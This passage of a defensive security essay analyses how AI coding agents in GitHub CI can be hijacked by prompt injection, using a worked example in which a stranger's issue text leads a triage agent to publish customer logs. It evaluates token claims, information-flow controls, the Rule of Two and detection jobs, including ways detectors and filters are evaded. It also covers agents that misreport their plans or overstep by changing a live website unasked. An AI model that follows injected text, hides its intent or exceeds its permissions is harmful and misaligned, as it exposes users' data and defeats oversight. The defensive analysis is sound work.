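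The hash, which covers the agent's standing instructions and core logic, and the model identifier are part of what Raut called the agent's "Behavioral DNA". When an agent requests a token, the issuing service looks up the agent in a registry and copies the hash its developer registered there into the token. The agent doesn't supply the hash because somebody might have tampered with the agent. The hash therefore describes the registered configuration, which may not be the one running. Anybody who can edit the registry can also make a malicious configuration look approved.

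Hardware attestation can provide evidence about the running software. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a part of a machine that the hardware isolates from everything else, including the machine's operator. When software starts there, the hardware hashes it and signs the hash. The token service checks the signature against the manufacturer's public keys and records the outcome in the token.

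For the triage job, attestation could show that nobody had replaced the agent's program or altered it from outside. It could also let the job safely store the private key that a key-bound token needs. It would cover the model only if the model also ran inside the protected environment. Many coding agents send their text to a model on the provider's servers, and the provider is the one that knows which version produced the response.

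None of this evidence changes when the agent reads the stranger's paragraph. The attacker adds text to the model's input, which the program is built to accept, and leaves the program and its standing instructions unchanged. "Behavioral DNA" is therefore a misleading name, since the same model and configuration can produce a short reply or a leak.

Claims about the agent are still useful when the danger comes from a fixed property of the agent. For example, if GitHub's token had contained the version of Gemini CLI, Google Cloud could have refused every version that ignored the allowlist in Google's triage workflow. But it could have done so only after somebody reported the problem, because the latest version ignored the allowlist too.

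A service could also use the model claim to assess risk. GPT-5.6 Luna was the only model in Nakibly and Babo's replay to carry out any attacks, so AWS's customer could reasonably refuse log access to jobs that use it. That policy would reduce the number of successful attacks, but the customer still couldn't tell from the claim whether the agent in a particular run was following an attacker's instructions.

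South and colleagues give the example of a text-only agent that logs in to a patient portal with a physician's ordinary credentials, can't process a video assessment, and gives a diagnosis without it. No attack caused this error. If the agent's credential had stated this limit, the portal could have asked a person to review the video. The claim would help in this case because the agent can't process video on any run.

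### What the agent is for

A company's website may pass one customer's request through a dozen internal services. Transaction Tokens, a draft from the IETF's OAuth working group, give those services a short-lived signed record of who started the request and what it concerns. A central token service issues the record and can replace it as the request moves between services. Raut, who works at Amazon, has proposed an extension for agents that adds a claim called `agentic_ctx`. The January 2026 version of Raut's draft had separate fields for the agent and for the person or system that started it.

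The April version came closest to a claim about purpose. Its `agentic_ctx` claim could include an `intent` field, which Raut defined as the high-level purpose of the transaction "from the agent's perspective". One example was checking production search services before a rise in traffic. Services were supposed to use the field for broad authorization decisions. `agentic_ctx` could also list permitted actions, such as `read`.

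The field was gone a month later, and the claim kept changing:

| Version | Main contents of `agentic_ctx` |
|---|---|
| April 2026 | the agent's type and version, its `intent`, permitted actions and environment |
| May 12, 2026 | configuration hash, model, hardware evidence, identity of the running program |
| May 22, 2026 | the current agent, the agent that started the chain, and the number of agents so far; other fields optional |
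| October 2026 | the same information about the chain, with optional session identifiers and an optional link to a store of further facts about agents |

Raut didn't explain the removal of `intent`, but the version that dropped it also had a rule against the token service relying on anything an agent reports about itself. A purpose stated from the agent's perspective would be hard to reconcile with that rule. The next version, Raut's second in May, limited the rule to fields that influence authorization.

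In October Raut moved facts about an agent that can change, such as its hardware status, out of the token. Services would query a separate store for them, because a token records only what was true when it was issued. The session identifier is the only field that still comes from the agent's side. It helps engineers find the right log after an incident, but services must not use it to decide on access.

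The April version also borrowed from Rich Authorization Requests, which the IETF published as RFC 9396 in 2023. Ordinary OAuth permissions are often single words, such as `billing`. A rich request contains structured entries that can specify a type of access, the permitted actions and the location. For example, a user might allow an agent to search only one folder, and the access token would record that limit. Raut wanted to copy these entries into `agentic_ctx` so that downstream services could enforce what the user had approved. The May versions dropped this too.

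An entry that records what the agent is allowed to do isn't a prediction of what it will do, so steering the agent can't make the entry false.

### The triage job's token with the new claims

The following token is an illustration. GitHub doesn't issue it, the added fields come from several proposals, and `delegated_by` and `assigned_task` are invented names. Suppose the triage agent requests it after reading quietfox88's longer issue.

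```
{
  "sub": "repo:octo-org/shop:ref:refs/heads/main",
  "event_name": "issues",
  "actor": "quietfox88",
  "act": {
    "sub": "triage-agent",
    "iss": "octo-org",
    "sub_profile": "ai_agent"
  },
  "delegated_by": "mira-dev",
  "model_id": "example-model-3",
  "manifest_hash": "sha256:9c1e...",
  "tee": "verified",
  "hop_count": 1,
  "assigned_task": "sort new issues and look up reported errors",
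  "authorization_details": [{
    "type": "log_access",
    "actions": ["read"],
    "locations": ["shop-error-logs"]
  }],
  "intent": "find the checkout error reported in this issue"
}
```

The model then follows the stranger's paragraph and prepares to publish the logs. The repository, the event and the actor are as accurate as before. This is what happens to the added fields:

| Field | Who could assert it | After the agent follows the stranger's text |
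|---|---|---|
| `act` | GitHub, if it could identify the program that asked | true, because the same agent is acting |
| `delegated_by` | mira-dev, by signing in advance | true, because she did delegate issue triage |
| `model_id` | the model's provider | true, because the model hasn't changed |
| `manifest_hash` | a registry of approved configurations | true, because the issue isn't part of the configuration |
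| `tee` | the hardware, through the manufacturer's keys | true, because nobody altered the program |
| `hop_count` | the token service | true, because no other agent took part |
| `assigned_task` | the maintainers | true, because the workflow still contains this task |
| `authorization_details` | the maintainers | true, because the agent still has only read access to the logs |
| `intent` | the agent | false, if the agent now plans to publish the logs |

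Every field except `intent` would have the same value for the plain crash report. AWS could verify all of those fields and still have no reason to treat the two runs differently.

The `hop_count` field is part of a defence that would almost work against this attack. Raut wants to prevent "identity laundering", in which an untrusted outside agent gets a trusted internal agent to make a request on its behalf. The token service can record the lowest assurance level of any agent in the chain, and no later agent can raise it. If an outside assistant rated "low" calls an internal billing agent rated "high", the request stays "low".

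quietfox88 uses the triage agent in much the same way, but he is a person who posted some text. He presents no token, so the service counts one agent and keeps whatever level the maintainers gave it. To lower the level, the service would need to know who wrote the text that the agent had read.

The model writes the `intent` field during the run, so its contents can vary. The agent might repeat its assigned task while planning something else, as in the example. It might write "look up yesterday's errors", which would be true of the attack and of many legitimate lookups. Or it might openly write "publish yesterday's log in full", because the stranger gave a friendly reason for the request. AWS could refuse a request with that last intent, but an attacker who knew about the field would add a sentence telling the agent what to put there.

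### Why a task claim can't attest the agent's intent

The maintainers and GitHub can vouch for the assigned task before the run begins, but the agent forms its plan only after it starts reading. Their signed statement therefore describes the instruction the agent received, and it remains accurate even if the agent abandons that instruction.

The model can state its current plan, but it has just read the attacker's text. If the text can change what the agent does, it may also change what the agent declares. Even without an attacker, a declaration can be a poor guide, as the experiment with Mythos 5 by Järviniemi and colleagues showed. A signature from GitHub on the declaration would prove that the agent had made it and that nobody had edited it afterwards, but not that it was sincere or that the plan would stay the same.

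Someone outside the model could try to infer the plan. Raut's May 22 version let organisations add risk scores and warnings of unusual behaviour to the token. Like `intent`, these could differ between quietfox88's two issues, but the agent wouldn't write them. A monitor that read both issues might well detect the request to paste the errors "in full".

But a risk score is an estimate, and signing it doesn't make it more accurate. When the triage agent first asks for log access, it has done much the same things in both runs, so the monitor would have to judge mostly from the issue's wording. An honest customer might also write "could you check yesterday's errors?" If the monitor is another language model, the stranger's text can mislead it as well. A high score may be a good reason to hold a request for review, provided nobody treats a low score as proof of good intent.

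### What a declared task is still good for

Supporters of task claims can accept all this and still want them, because a service needs no information about an agent's plan to refuse an operation that the agent's task never requires. For example, if the trust policy of octo-org/shop's upload role also required the declared task to be `site-upload`, AWS would refuse the triage job, whether a stranger had steered the agent or the agent had decided on its own to correct a misspelt link.

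The maintainers must declare the task, because an agent that could choose the value could write `site-upload` to get the upload role. An environment claim, which GitHub already signs, would give the same protection. A task claim would mainly be more convenient for an organisation with hundreds of repositories, which could write one rule for all triage jobs instead of tracking environments and file names.

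A service also needs the task in a form it can test. People could disagree about whether "sort new issues" includes repairing a link. South and colleagues conclude that natural-language limits are not reliable enough on their own, because terms such as "sensitive data" mean different things in different contexts. They recommend structured limits on resources as the foundation, because a tricked model can't exceed them. A language model may translate a person's plain instructions into such limits, and the person then checks the result. The maintainers could do this once, when they write the workflow, before any stranger's text is involved.

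An entry in the style of Rich Authorization Requests could limit the triage agent to reading the time and message of each error. If the service that holds the logs supported that restriction, the agent would never receive the part of each record that identifies who was logged in. It could still publish an email address that appeared in an error message. A fixed script could narrow access further by copying the hour of the crash from a field in the issue form into the entry. If the agent then followed quietfox88's paragraph, it would have only an hour of error messages to publish instead of a day of customer records.

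AWS can't stop the agent from publishing the data, because the agent posts the comment through GitHub. A task claim in both credentials would help only if one of the services could detect that the comment contained data from the other. The comment would have to be checked against the task when the agent posts it.

Auditors are better placed because they can look at both records afterwards. In Raut's October version, a transaction identifier stays the same throughout the chain, and the token service should log every token it issues under that identifier. With something similar in octo-org/shop, an auditor could find the declared task, the log request and the public comment together. The auditor could then easily question why a task declared as "Sort new issues" involved several thousand lines of error logs. By then the customers' addresses would be public, but the maintainers could remove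 the comment, warn the customers and look for other runs that did the same.

Comparing an agent's actions with its declared task will not reveal an agent that reads too much while staying within that task, and a vague task makes almost any action look acceptable. The record is most useful when someone reviews it and the maintainers have described the task narrowly.

### Who backs the proposals

Only two of the proposals are finished IETF specifications. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft, and it expires after six months unless its author renews it. An individual draft doesn't have a working group's endorsement.

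| Proposal | Standing | Who backs it |
|---|---|---|
| `act` in OAuth Token Exchange | published as RFC 8693 in 2020 | IETF |
| Rich Authorization Requests | published as RFC 9396 in 2023 | IETF |
| OAuth Actor Profile | individual draft of April 2026, with an expiry date of November 1 | McGuinness, independent |
| Verifiable actor chains | draft of June 2026 | authors at companies including JPMorgan Chase, Telefonica and Aryaka |
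| Transaction Tokens for Agents | draft under Raut's own name, revised in October 2026 | Raut, of Amazon |
| Delegation tokens | research paper of 2025 | researchers at MIT, Oxford, Harvard and other institutions |
| OIDC-A | proposed extension of OpenID Connect | its author |

Raut's draft had no formal standing at the IETF in June, though it lists Atul Tulshibagwale, an author of the underlying Transaction Tokens draft, as a contributor. An Amazon engineer wrote the draft, but that doesn't mean AWS plans to support the claim. The four versions since April differ so much that a company that built its policies on `intent` in the spring would already have had to replace them.

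Even with a finished standard, the maintainers of octo-org/shop would need GitHub to add the claims to its tokens and the cloud service to let customers test them. On AWS, for example, a new task claim would have no effect until AWS added it to the claims that a policy can test or the maintainers found a way to include it in the subject.

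## Restricting the job according to whose text the agent has read

In the extended token for octo-org/shop, only the field that the agent wrote itself could differ between quietfox88's plain crash report and the copy with the extra paragraph. Another approach is to record whose text the agent has read, rather than what it intends. Such a record is called input provenance. GitHub stores every issue with its author's account, so it can establish who posted a text without interpreting it. A service can then reduce the job's authority once the agent has read a stranger's text. This limits what any stranger's text can lead to, but it doesn't detect attacks, since quietfox88 wrote both issues and both get the same treatment.

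### What GitHub can already filter

The `event_name` and `actor` claims give rough provenance by showing what started the job and whose account did it. Maintainers can also restrict who may start the agent, for example to people with write access. Wang and colleagues examined 1,033 ready-made actions and found that only 21 offered a setting for this. That count makes the actions look a little worse than they are, because 301 of them don't call a language model, and the researchers could have missed checks that run by default without a visible setting.

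GitHub Agentic Workflows also has integrity filters, which check each item the agent tries to read. A gateway stands between the agent and GitHub's data. When the agent asks for a list of issues, the gateway removes every item below a minimum level, logs the removal and passes on the shorter list. GitHub derives the level from the author's standing in the repository and from whether the project has merged the content:

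| Level | What qualifies |
|---|---|
| `merged` | merged pull requests and commits on the default branch, whoever wrote them |
| `approved` | content by owners, members and collaborators, by trusted bots such as Dependabot, and everything in private repositories |
| `unapproved` | content by contributors and first-time contributors |
| `none` | content by everyone else, except accounts the maintainers have blocked |

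Public repositories default to a minimum of `approved`, so the filter would hide quietfox88's issue, and nearly every other customer's, from the triage agent. GitHub suggests `unapproved` for community triage, but that would still exclude quietfox88 and most other people who report a broken checkout, because they have no history with the project. The `none` setting admits everyone, and GitHub advises maintainers who use it to review the agent's output before applying it.

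A maintainer can also admit a single issue by adding an approval label. This would suit octo-org/shop, where mira-dev could read each new issue and label the harmless ones. However, GitHub's published rules compute the level from the author and the labels, not the time of the last edit. Unless another part of the product prevents it, an issue could therefore stay approved after a stranger edits it, as in the edited-issue attack on Claude Code Action.

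### Why provenance recorded at the start goes stale

Suppose mira-dev opens an issue herself about slow payments. The triage job's token correctly lists her as the actor, and at first the agent has read only what maintainers wrote. The agent then opens three strangers' issues, the error log containing customers' text, and a payment company's website. If the job now requests another token, it will contain nothing about these other writers.

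Integrity filters avoid part of this problem because they check each item when the agent asks for it. But they cover only content from GitHub, so they would not check the log or the website. *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, from GitHub's research group, GitHub Next, describes plans to add other sources such as Jira and Slack. It also notes that the product records which private repositories data came from but doesn't yet use this record to stop leaks.

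### Labels that follow the text

The filters are a simple application of information-flow control, an established security method. Every piece of data gets a label, anything derived from it inherits the label, and a program outside the language model checks the labels before each sensitive action. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft worked out how to apply the method to agents.

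In their scheme, a label can list who may have written a text and who is allowed to read it. If the model has read texts with labels *ℓ₁* to *ℓₙ*, its output gets the combined label

*ℓ = ℓ₁ ⊔ ℓ₂ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ*

The symbol ⊔ stands for the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as each input's label. Its possible writers are everyone who could have written any of the texts, and its permitted readers are only those who may read all of them. The output inherits the restrictions of every input for the same reason that TaintAWI treats a model's whole answer as untrusted.

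For quietfox88's longer issue, the labels in the triage job would develop like this:

| What the agent has read or written so far | Possible writers | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| The standing instruction | maintainers | everyone |
| The new issue | maintainers, quietfox88 | everyone |
| Yesterday's error log | maintainers, quietfox88, customers | maintainers |
| The draft reply | maintainers, quietfox88, customers | maintainers |

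Costa and colleagues give two basic rules for checking an action. The integrity rule allows a consequential action only if trusted people wrote everything that influenced it. The confidentiality rule allows the agent to send data only to places where every reader has permission to see that data. The confidentiality rule stops the leak, because anyone can read a comment on a public issue but only the maintainers may read the log. The integrity rule would stop the leak earlier if the maintainers classified opening the log as a consequential action.

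A harmless crash report gets the same labels, so the rules would also block the agent's helpful reply to it. FIDES, a system by Costa and colleagues, reduces this problem by hiding untrusted text from the model that plans the work. It stores the text in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. If the planning model needs information from the text, it queries a second model that has no tools. FIDES can restrict the second model's answer to yes or no, or to a choice from a fixed list.

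In octo-org/shop, the second model could read the issue and the log and return "known crash", "new crash" or "no matching error". The planner would then post the reply that the maintainers had written in advance for that answer. A stranger might still cause a wrong answer, but the three fixed replies can't reveal customers' email addresses. The maintainers would have to explicitly permit this small release of information, since even "known crash" reveals something about the log.

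Costa and colleagues prove a guarantee that covers direct flows of data, but an observer may still learn a little from which actions the agent takes. The researchers accept this because preventing it would essentially mean forbidding the agent any publicly visible action once it had read something secret.

### What the protection costs in completed tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks and a set of prompt injections. Using GPT-4o, an ordinary agent carried out 152 injections, and FIDES with its rules switched off carried out 21. With the rules on, no injections succeeded against either agent. The researchers discounted some successes that the benchmark had misjudged or that the rules deliberately allowed.

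The rules also prevented legitimate work. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed when nobody attacked:

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no rules | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary, with rules | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, with rules | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Adding the rules to the ordinary agent cut average completion across the four groups from 84% to 42%. FIDES recovered part of the loss, reaching 50%. OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, did better, completing 68% of the travel tasks under FIDES. Many of the remaining failures were by design. Some banking tasks, for example, tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the rules are meant to prevent. The triage agent has a similar task when a customer asks it to check the logs for three o'clock. The experiment left out the restricted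 answers because few benchmark tasks needed them, so it doesn't show how well they would work for triage.

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere introduced in 2025, has the planning model write a complete program before any untrusted text arrives. A second model without tools handles that text, and an interpreter runs the program and tracks where each value came from. For the triage agent, a simplified program might look like this:

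```
issue = get_issue()
kind = reader("Bug or question?", issue)
if kind == "bug":
    log = read_log("yesterday")
    answer = reader("Is this crash in the log?", issue, log)
    post_comment(answer)
```

The stranger's paragraph can't add a step, such as uploading a new website, but it can affect which branch the program takes and can lead the second model, `reader`, to put the whole log into `answer`. CaMeL therefore also needs a rule that blocks `post_comment` from using values derived from the log.

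According to the survey *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stops nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks with comparable task performance. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues later measured a larger loss in performance in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which tested CaMeL on AssetOpsBench, a set of multi-step professional tasks for teams of agents. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The researchers had configured no rules about data, so stricter settings might lower it further.

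They also adapted AgentDojo for teams of agents. Attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL and in 0.2% when each agent used it. All the remaining attacks succeeded because one agent placed untrusted text in its request to another, which treated the whole request as a trusted instruction. In a separate demonstration, a planted database entry reached a notification agent this way and made it email job applicants' details to an outsider.

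Multi-CaMeL, an extension by Peters-Gill and colleagues, sends instructions and untrusted values through separate channels. It stopped every attack in the benchmark but lowered task completion on AssetOpsBench by a further 3.2 points on average. However, the attacks are not especially hard, since GPT-5.5 resisted all of them without CaMeL. The researchers warn against reading GPT-5.5's result as general immunity.

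The same mistake could happen between two agents in a repository. If Copilot, one of GitHub's trusted bots, quoted quietfox88's paragraph in a comment, the integrity filter would apparently rate the comment `approved` because Copilot posted it. A second agent could then read the paragraph even if the filter had hidden the original issue.

### The Rule of Two

Maintainers who don't want to label every piece of text can use a coarser rule. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) lists three properties and allows an unsupervised agent at most two of them in one session:

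- it processes untrustworthy input
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it can change things or communicate with the outside

The triage agent in octo-org/shop has all three, since it reads strangers' issues, opens customer logs and posts public comments. Its maintainers could restrict it to issues by trusted authors, remove its access to the logs, or have a person approve each comment. The agent in the GitLost attack also had all three, and removing any one of them would have prevented the leak.

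Meta also allows an agent to switch properties once during a session. The triage agent could begin with permission to read issues and post comments, then permanently lose the ability to post when it opens the logs. It would then send its findings to the maintainers through a private channel. This is easier to set up than FIDES because it uses a simple switch instead of tracking individual texts, but it also blocks harmless replies that FIDES could permit.

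### A claim that changes during the run

Neither FIDES nor CaMeL changes the token a CI job uses to get its cloud credentials. As an illustration, GitHub could add a claim to that token called `input_trust`, which it doesn't offer now. The claim would start as "trusted", change to "untrusted" when an outsider's text reached the agent, and stay that way for the rest of the run. GitHub would sign the current value in each new OIDC token the job requested, and a trust policy could test it.

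Raut's May draft for agent tokens allows for provenance but doesn't specify how to express it. In October, Raut moved provenance to the separate store of facts about agents.

Unlike a declared intent, `input_trust` would not depend on what the agent writes about itself. GitHub could set it from the event that started the job and from the items that the job fetches with its GITHUB_TOKEN. For octo-org/shop, the claim would add something to a policy that accepts only maintainers as actors:

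| Run | Policy that tests the actor | Policy that tests `input_trust` |
|---|---|---|
| mira-dev opens an issue, and the agent has read only that | accepts | accepts |
| mira-dev pushes a change, and the agent has read all open issues | accepts | refuses |
| mira-dev labels quietfox88's issue, and the agent has read it | accepts | refuses |
| quietfox88 opens an honest crash report | refuses | refuses |

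The order of the agent's actions would now matter. If the agent searched strangers' issues for duplicates before requesting access to the logs, the request would be refused even when the agent was working on mira-dev's own report. Costa and colleagues saw a similar failure when a model fetched a list of Slack channels it didn't need and lost the trust required for the rest of the task.

The maintainers could also require the claim to be "trusted" for the upload role but not for the log-reading role. After reading customers' reports, the agent could then still investigate their crashes but could no longer obtain the credential for changing the website.

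GitHub would have trouble keeping the claim accurate. Anyone can read a public issue without logging in, so an agent with a shell could fetch it as an ordinary web page, and GitHub would have no record linking that request to the job. GitHub would have to route all the job's traffic through a gateway or set the claim to "untrusted" whenever the job had open internet access. It would also have to treat the shop's logs as untrusted, because customers can influence their contents.

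A trust policy also tests the claim only when the job exchanges its token. If the agent got the log credential first and read quietfox88's issue a minute later, AWS would keep accepting the credential until it expired. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) considers a similar problem in chains of agents, where an agent's credential is still valid but the party that delegated to it has become less trustworthy. It separates the authority an agent has received from the part it may use at the moment. For octo-org/shop, this would require AWS to check the current label at each log request, or the job to present a fresh token each time.

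Even that wouldn't stop an agent from reading the logs while its input was still trusted and then following a stranger's request to publish them. GitHub would also have to withdraw the job's permission to post comments once the job had received the log credential, as in Meta's one-way switch.

### Where provenance falls short

Provenance identifies the account that posted a text, which may not belong to the person who wrote it. If mira-dev copies a customer's email into an issue, GitHub records her as the author and the label stays "trusted". Dependabot's pull requests often quote release notes written by strangers, yet the filter rates them `approved`. *Conflux* (2026), which describes another system that restricts agents by the source of their input, calls accurate provenance its most contestable assumption. GitHub Next warns that the filters would accept malicious comments posted from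 a maintainer's stolen account.

Provenance is still useful despite this objection. quietfox88 can open an issue in a minute, but a maintainer will paste his paragraph only if she cooperates with him or makes a mistake. However, a "trusted" label shows only that the text came through a trusted account, so a role that could do serious damage needs further protection.

A more practical objection for octo-org/shop is that nearly every triage run would end up untrusted. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this general problem label explosion, where labels accumulate until they no longer distinguish anything. In *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture*, Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues (2026) tested a simple trusted-or-untrusted lock on twelve harmless coding workflows, and it rejected ten of them. Their own system, which has four levels of trust and tracks secrecy separately,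 rejected none. They tested only twelve workflows and chose them themselves, so this is weak evidence that finer labels would do as well elsewhere, but the result for the simple lock is consistent with the losses that Costa and colleagues measured.

*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) offers another way to reduce the losses. It lets the model that handles untrusted data use tools, and restricts them only after the model has read such data. This would help a job that does most of its work before it reads a stranger's text. The triage job reads such text at the start, so `input_trust` would be a complicated way to refuse every run that an issue starts. A policy on `event_name` can already do that where the cloud supports it. The changing claim would be more useful for a job that usually reads only the maintainers' text, such as one that investigates failed tests and occasionally opens an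 outside issue.

A trusted label also doesn't protect against an agent that oversteps without an attacker. Suppose mira-dev, not a customer, reports the misspelt checkout link, and the agent requests the upload role to correct it on the live website. Everything the agent read came from a maintainer, so `input_trust` remains "trusted" and AWS issues the credential. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that models can misread a user's intentions or make unnecessary tool calls even when all their data is trusted, and Meta lists agent mistakes among the problems its rule doesn't solve.

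Secrecy rules do cover some of these mistakes. A check that keeps log data out of public comments works whether a stranger requested the data or the agent thought posting it would help. The website correction involves no secret data, so neither kind of label would stop it.

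## Keeping credentials away from the agent and checking each action

The maintainers of octo-org/shop could limit the triage agent's job to actions that would be harmless even under the worst possible input. It would then make no difference whether a stranger had steered the agent or the agent had decided on its own to correct the website. This follows the principle of least privilege, which means giving a program only the permissions its task needs. It is the best answer to the problem of agent intent because the maintainers no longer need the missing evidence of what the agent intends.

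The premise that reviewed code does only what its reviewers accepted requires the agent's behaviour *f(w, m, x, s)* to lie in the accepted set *A* for every model version, text and random draw. Nobody can establish that by predicting the model. But let *R(w)* be everything the job is able to do, whatever the model chooses. If

*R(w) ⊆ A*

then the premise holds for the agent too. A reviewer can check this condition by reading the job's permissions and the cloud roles it can obtain, provided that the platform enforces them. In practice, she imagines that quietfox88 picks every action himself and asks whether the maintainers could live with the result.

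### An agent that only adds labels

If the maintainers remove the log-reading role and the permission to comment, the agent can only label issues. The worst outcome then seems to be a few wrong labels, which somebody can correct in a minute.

But labels can have other effects. GitHub's *Safe Outputs*, the reference for actions that agents can request in GitHub Agentic Workflows, notes that projects often use labels starting with a tilde to trigger workflows. GitHub also lets maintainers choose labels that raise an issue to the `approved` level in its integrity filters. An agent that can apply any label could therefore mark quietfox88's issue as safe for other agents to read. RyotaK also pointed out that GitHub's permission for labelling issues allows editing other people's issues.

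The maintainers therefore need rules narrower than GitHub's own permissions. In Agentic Workflows, they can list the labels an agent may add and block others by pattern. By default, the agent can label only the issue that started the run, and it can't create new labels. If the list contains only "bug", "question" and "duplicate", and none of them triggers anything, the worst result is a misfiled issue, so the maintainers don't need to know what the agent intended. But the agent can no longer look up crashes, and the maintainers had given it access to AWS for that purpose.

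### An agent that writes or deploys code

Least privilege offers less protection when an agent's task is to repair bugs. The agent must be able to edit the shop's checkout code, and an edit can fix a crash or send customers' card numbers to an outsider. Both edits are to the same file, so no permission allows one and forbids the other. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, consider it infeasible to list every operation an agent may perform and recommend limiting the resources it can reach, for example by letting it edit proposals but not budgets. That would keep a repair agent away from the shop's payment settings, but the agent would still need access to the checkout code.

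The maintainers can still let the agent propose changes without letting it make them. GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)* describes how this works in Agentic Workflows. The agent edits a copy of the repository, and the system saves its changes as a patch. After the agent finishes, a separate job applies the patch to a new branch and opens a pull request. By default, the agent gets one pull request per run, with at most 100 files and 1,024 kilobytes of changes, and the pull request doesn't start other CI jobs. The pull request is a draft unless the maintainers choose otherwise, and the agent can't override that choice.

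GitHub adds protection for files that control how software gets built, such as dependency lists, workflow files and agents' instruction files. GitHub's *Threat Detection* gives two different defaults for a patch that changes one of these files. According to the text, the patch fails, but according to a table of options, the system opens the pull request and requests changes in a review. Maintainers should therefore choose a setting explicitly.

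A harmful line in the checkout file would pass all these limits. A maintainer has to find it during review, and if she misses it, the upload job will publish it with a valid token. In CI security, a person ordinarily reads the code that will run. This is safer than letting the agent change the website directly, but it takes the reviewer time, and an agent can write patches faster than she can read them.

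An agent that decides when to deploy needs less freedom. It can name a commit, and a script can publish that commit after checking that it is the newest on the main branch and has passed its tests. A stranger who manipulated the agent could then only make it publish reviewed code at a bad time. If the script accepted any commit from main, the stranger could make the agent restore an old version with a known security hole.

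### Splitting the job

Because the permission to request an OIDC token belongs to a whole job, the maintainers can withhold it from the agent by splitting the triage job in two. In simplified form, the workflow would look like this:

```
jobs:
  agent:
    permissions:
      contents: read
      issues: read
    # a model reads the issue and writes answer.json
  lookup:
    needs: agent
    permissions:
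      issues: write
      id-token: write
    # a script checks answer.json, searches the log and replies
```

The agent job can read the issue but can't change anything on GitHub or request a token. Its model writes an answer with two fields, a label and the hour of the crash. The lookup job contains no model. Its script checks that the label is on the list and that the hour is a whole number from 0 to 23. It then requests the token, exchanges it for the log-reading credential and searches the errors from that hour. Finally, it adds the label and posts one of three replies the maintainers wrote in advance.

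If quietfox88 asks for yesterday's log in full, the agent has no field for passing on the request and no access to the log. He can still influence the label and the hour, and learn from the reply whether the shop had a matching error in that hour. The split also covers the misspelt checkout link, because the agent can't obtain the upload role, no matter who reported the problem or how hard the agent tries to help.

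The token is good evidence again, because the job that requests it runs commands that a reviewer has read. But both jobs run on the main branch, so their tokens would have the same default subject. If somebody later added `id-token: write` to the agent job, AWS would accept its token. The maintainers can prevent this by giving the lookup job its own environment, as they could for the upload job.

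Splitting the job makes the agent less useful. It can't read the errors, so it can't notice when two differently worded reports have the same cause. The maintainers could give that work to another agent that reads the logs and reports only to them.

The split also fails if the lookup script uses the agent's answer without checking it. Some of the workflows that Wang and colleagues confirmed as exploitable pasted a model's answer straight into a shell command, so text written by a stranger could run as code. Sharing other files between the jobs can also defeat the split. At Cline, the attacker apparently got from the triage job to the release job through a shared cache.

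### GitHub Agentic Workflows, stage by stage

GitHub built this separation into Agentic Workflows. According to GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), the designers assumed that an agent will try to read and write things it shouldn't and will misuse the channels it legitimately has. They wanted the agent to have no access to secrets.

The protection starts when a maintainer compiles the plain-language task into a workflow file. The compiler ties each third-party action to an exact commit. According to GitHub's *Security Architecture*, its strict mode also rejects write permissions, wildcards in the list of permitted internet domains, and outdated setting names. The name check is a sensible response to the kind of mistake that disabled the allowlist in Google's Gemini CLI workflow, but it covers the compiler's own settings and not necessarily every agent's.

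The workflow cleans the text of each new issue before the agent reads it. It disables mentions of other users, removes control characters, replaces links to unlisted domains and shortens very long texts. This removes several technical tricks, but quietfox88's request is only ordinary English.

The agent then runs in a container, an isolated environment on the runner, with read-only access to GitHub. A firewall lets it contact only the domains the maintainers have listed. Two trusted programs outside the container hold the keys the agent would otherwise need. One forwards its requests to the language model, and the other connects it to tools such as GitHub's search. An agent that searches its environment for secrets, as Claude did in RyotaK's attack, should find none of these keys. But GitHub warns that the program forwarding model requests doesn't distinguish the agent from other code in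 the same container. Malicious code there could run up the owner's bill without access to the key.

The agent can't post a comment itself. It submits a structured request, which the system stores until the agent has finished. A separate detection job then uses another model to check the stored requests for signs of prompt injection, leaked secrets and malicious code. If that model reports a threat or the check crashes, the system applies none of the requests.

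By default, GitHub uses the same AI engine for detection as for the original task, so text that misleads the agent may also mislead the detector. The detector's definition of a leaked secret covers keys, tokens and passwords but doesn't mention customers' email addresses, so it might let quietfox88's comment through. The maintainers can add their own instructions, or a script that blocks anything formatted like an email address. Instructions hidden in text can't change what the script blocks, but a stranger could get around it by asking the agent to spell the addresses differently.

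If attacks are as rare as the measurements suggest, most of the detector's alarms are likely to be false. Most of the model's attack labels in the study by Nakibly and Babo were also false. GitHub lets people with admin or maintain access replay stored requests that the detector has blocked, so a maintainer who has seen many false alarms may replay a real attack without reading it.

If the detector finds nothing, another job applies the requests with its own write permissions. According to GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification*, this job checks the structure of each request and compares it against numerical limits and allowlists. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common interface between agents and tools.) The default limit is one comment per run, and the system removes hidden HTML comments and links to unlisted domains. These checks restrict the form of a comment much more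 than its meaning. Levi's GitLost attack leaked private content through a comment that the workflow permitted.

The read-only default also has an exception that affects cloud access. GitHub allows `id-token: write` in these workflows without any declared output, because the permission can't change the repository. The compiler issues a reminder to check the cloud's trust policies, but the reminder doesn't count as a warning and never blocks the workflow. The cloud role determines what the resulting credential can change, and a credential for octo-org/shop's upload role can replace the whole website.

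The container and the firewall may still keep the agent from requesting or using a token. But a maintainer might add the permission so that a setup step can log in to AWS before the agent starts. Many command-line tools store credentials in the user's home directory, and one of the sandbox's modes shares that directory with the agent. GitHub hides selected paths from the agent, but the maintainer should check that the credentials file is among them.

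### Credential brokers

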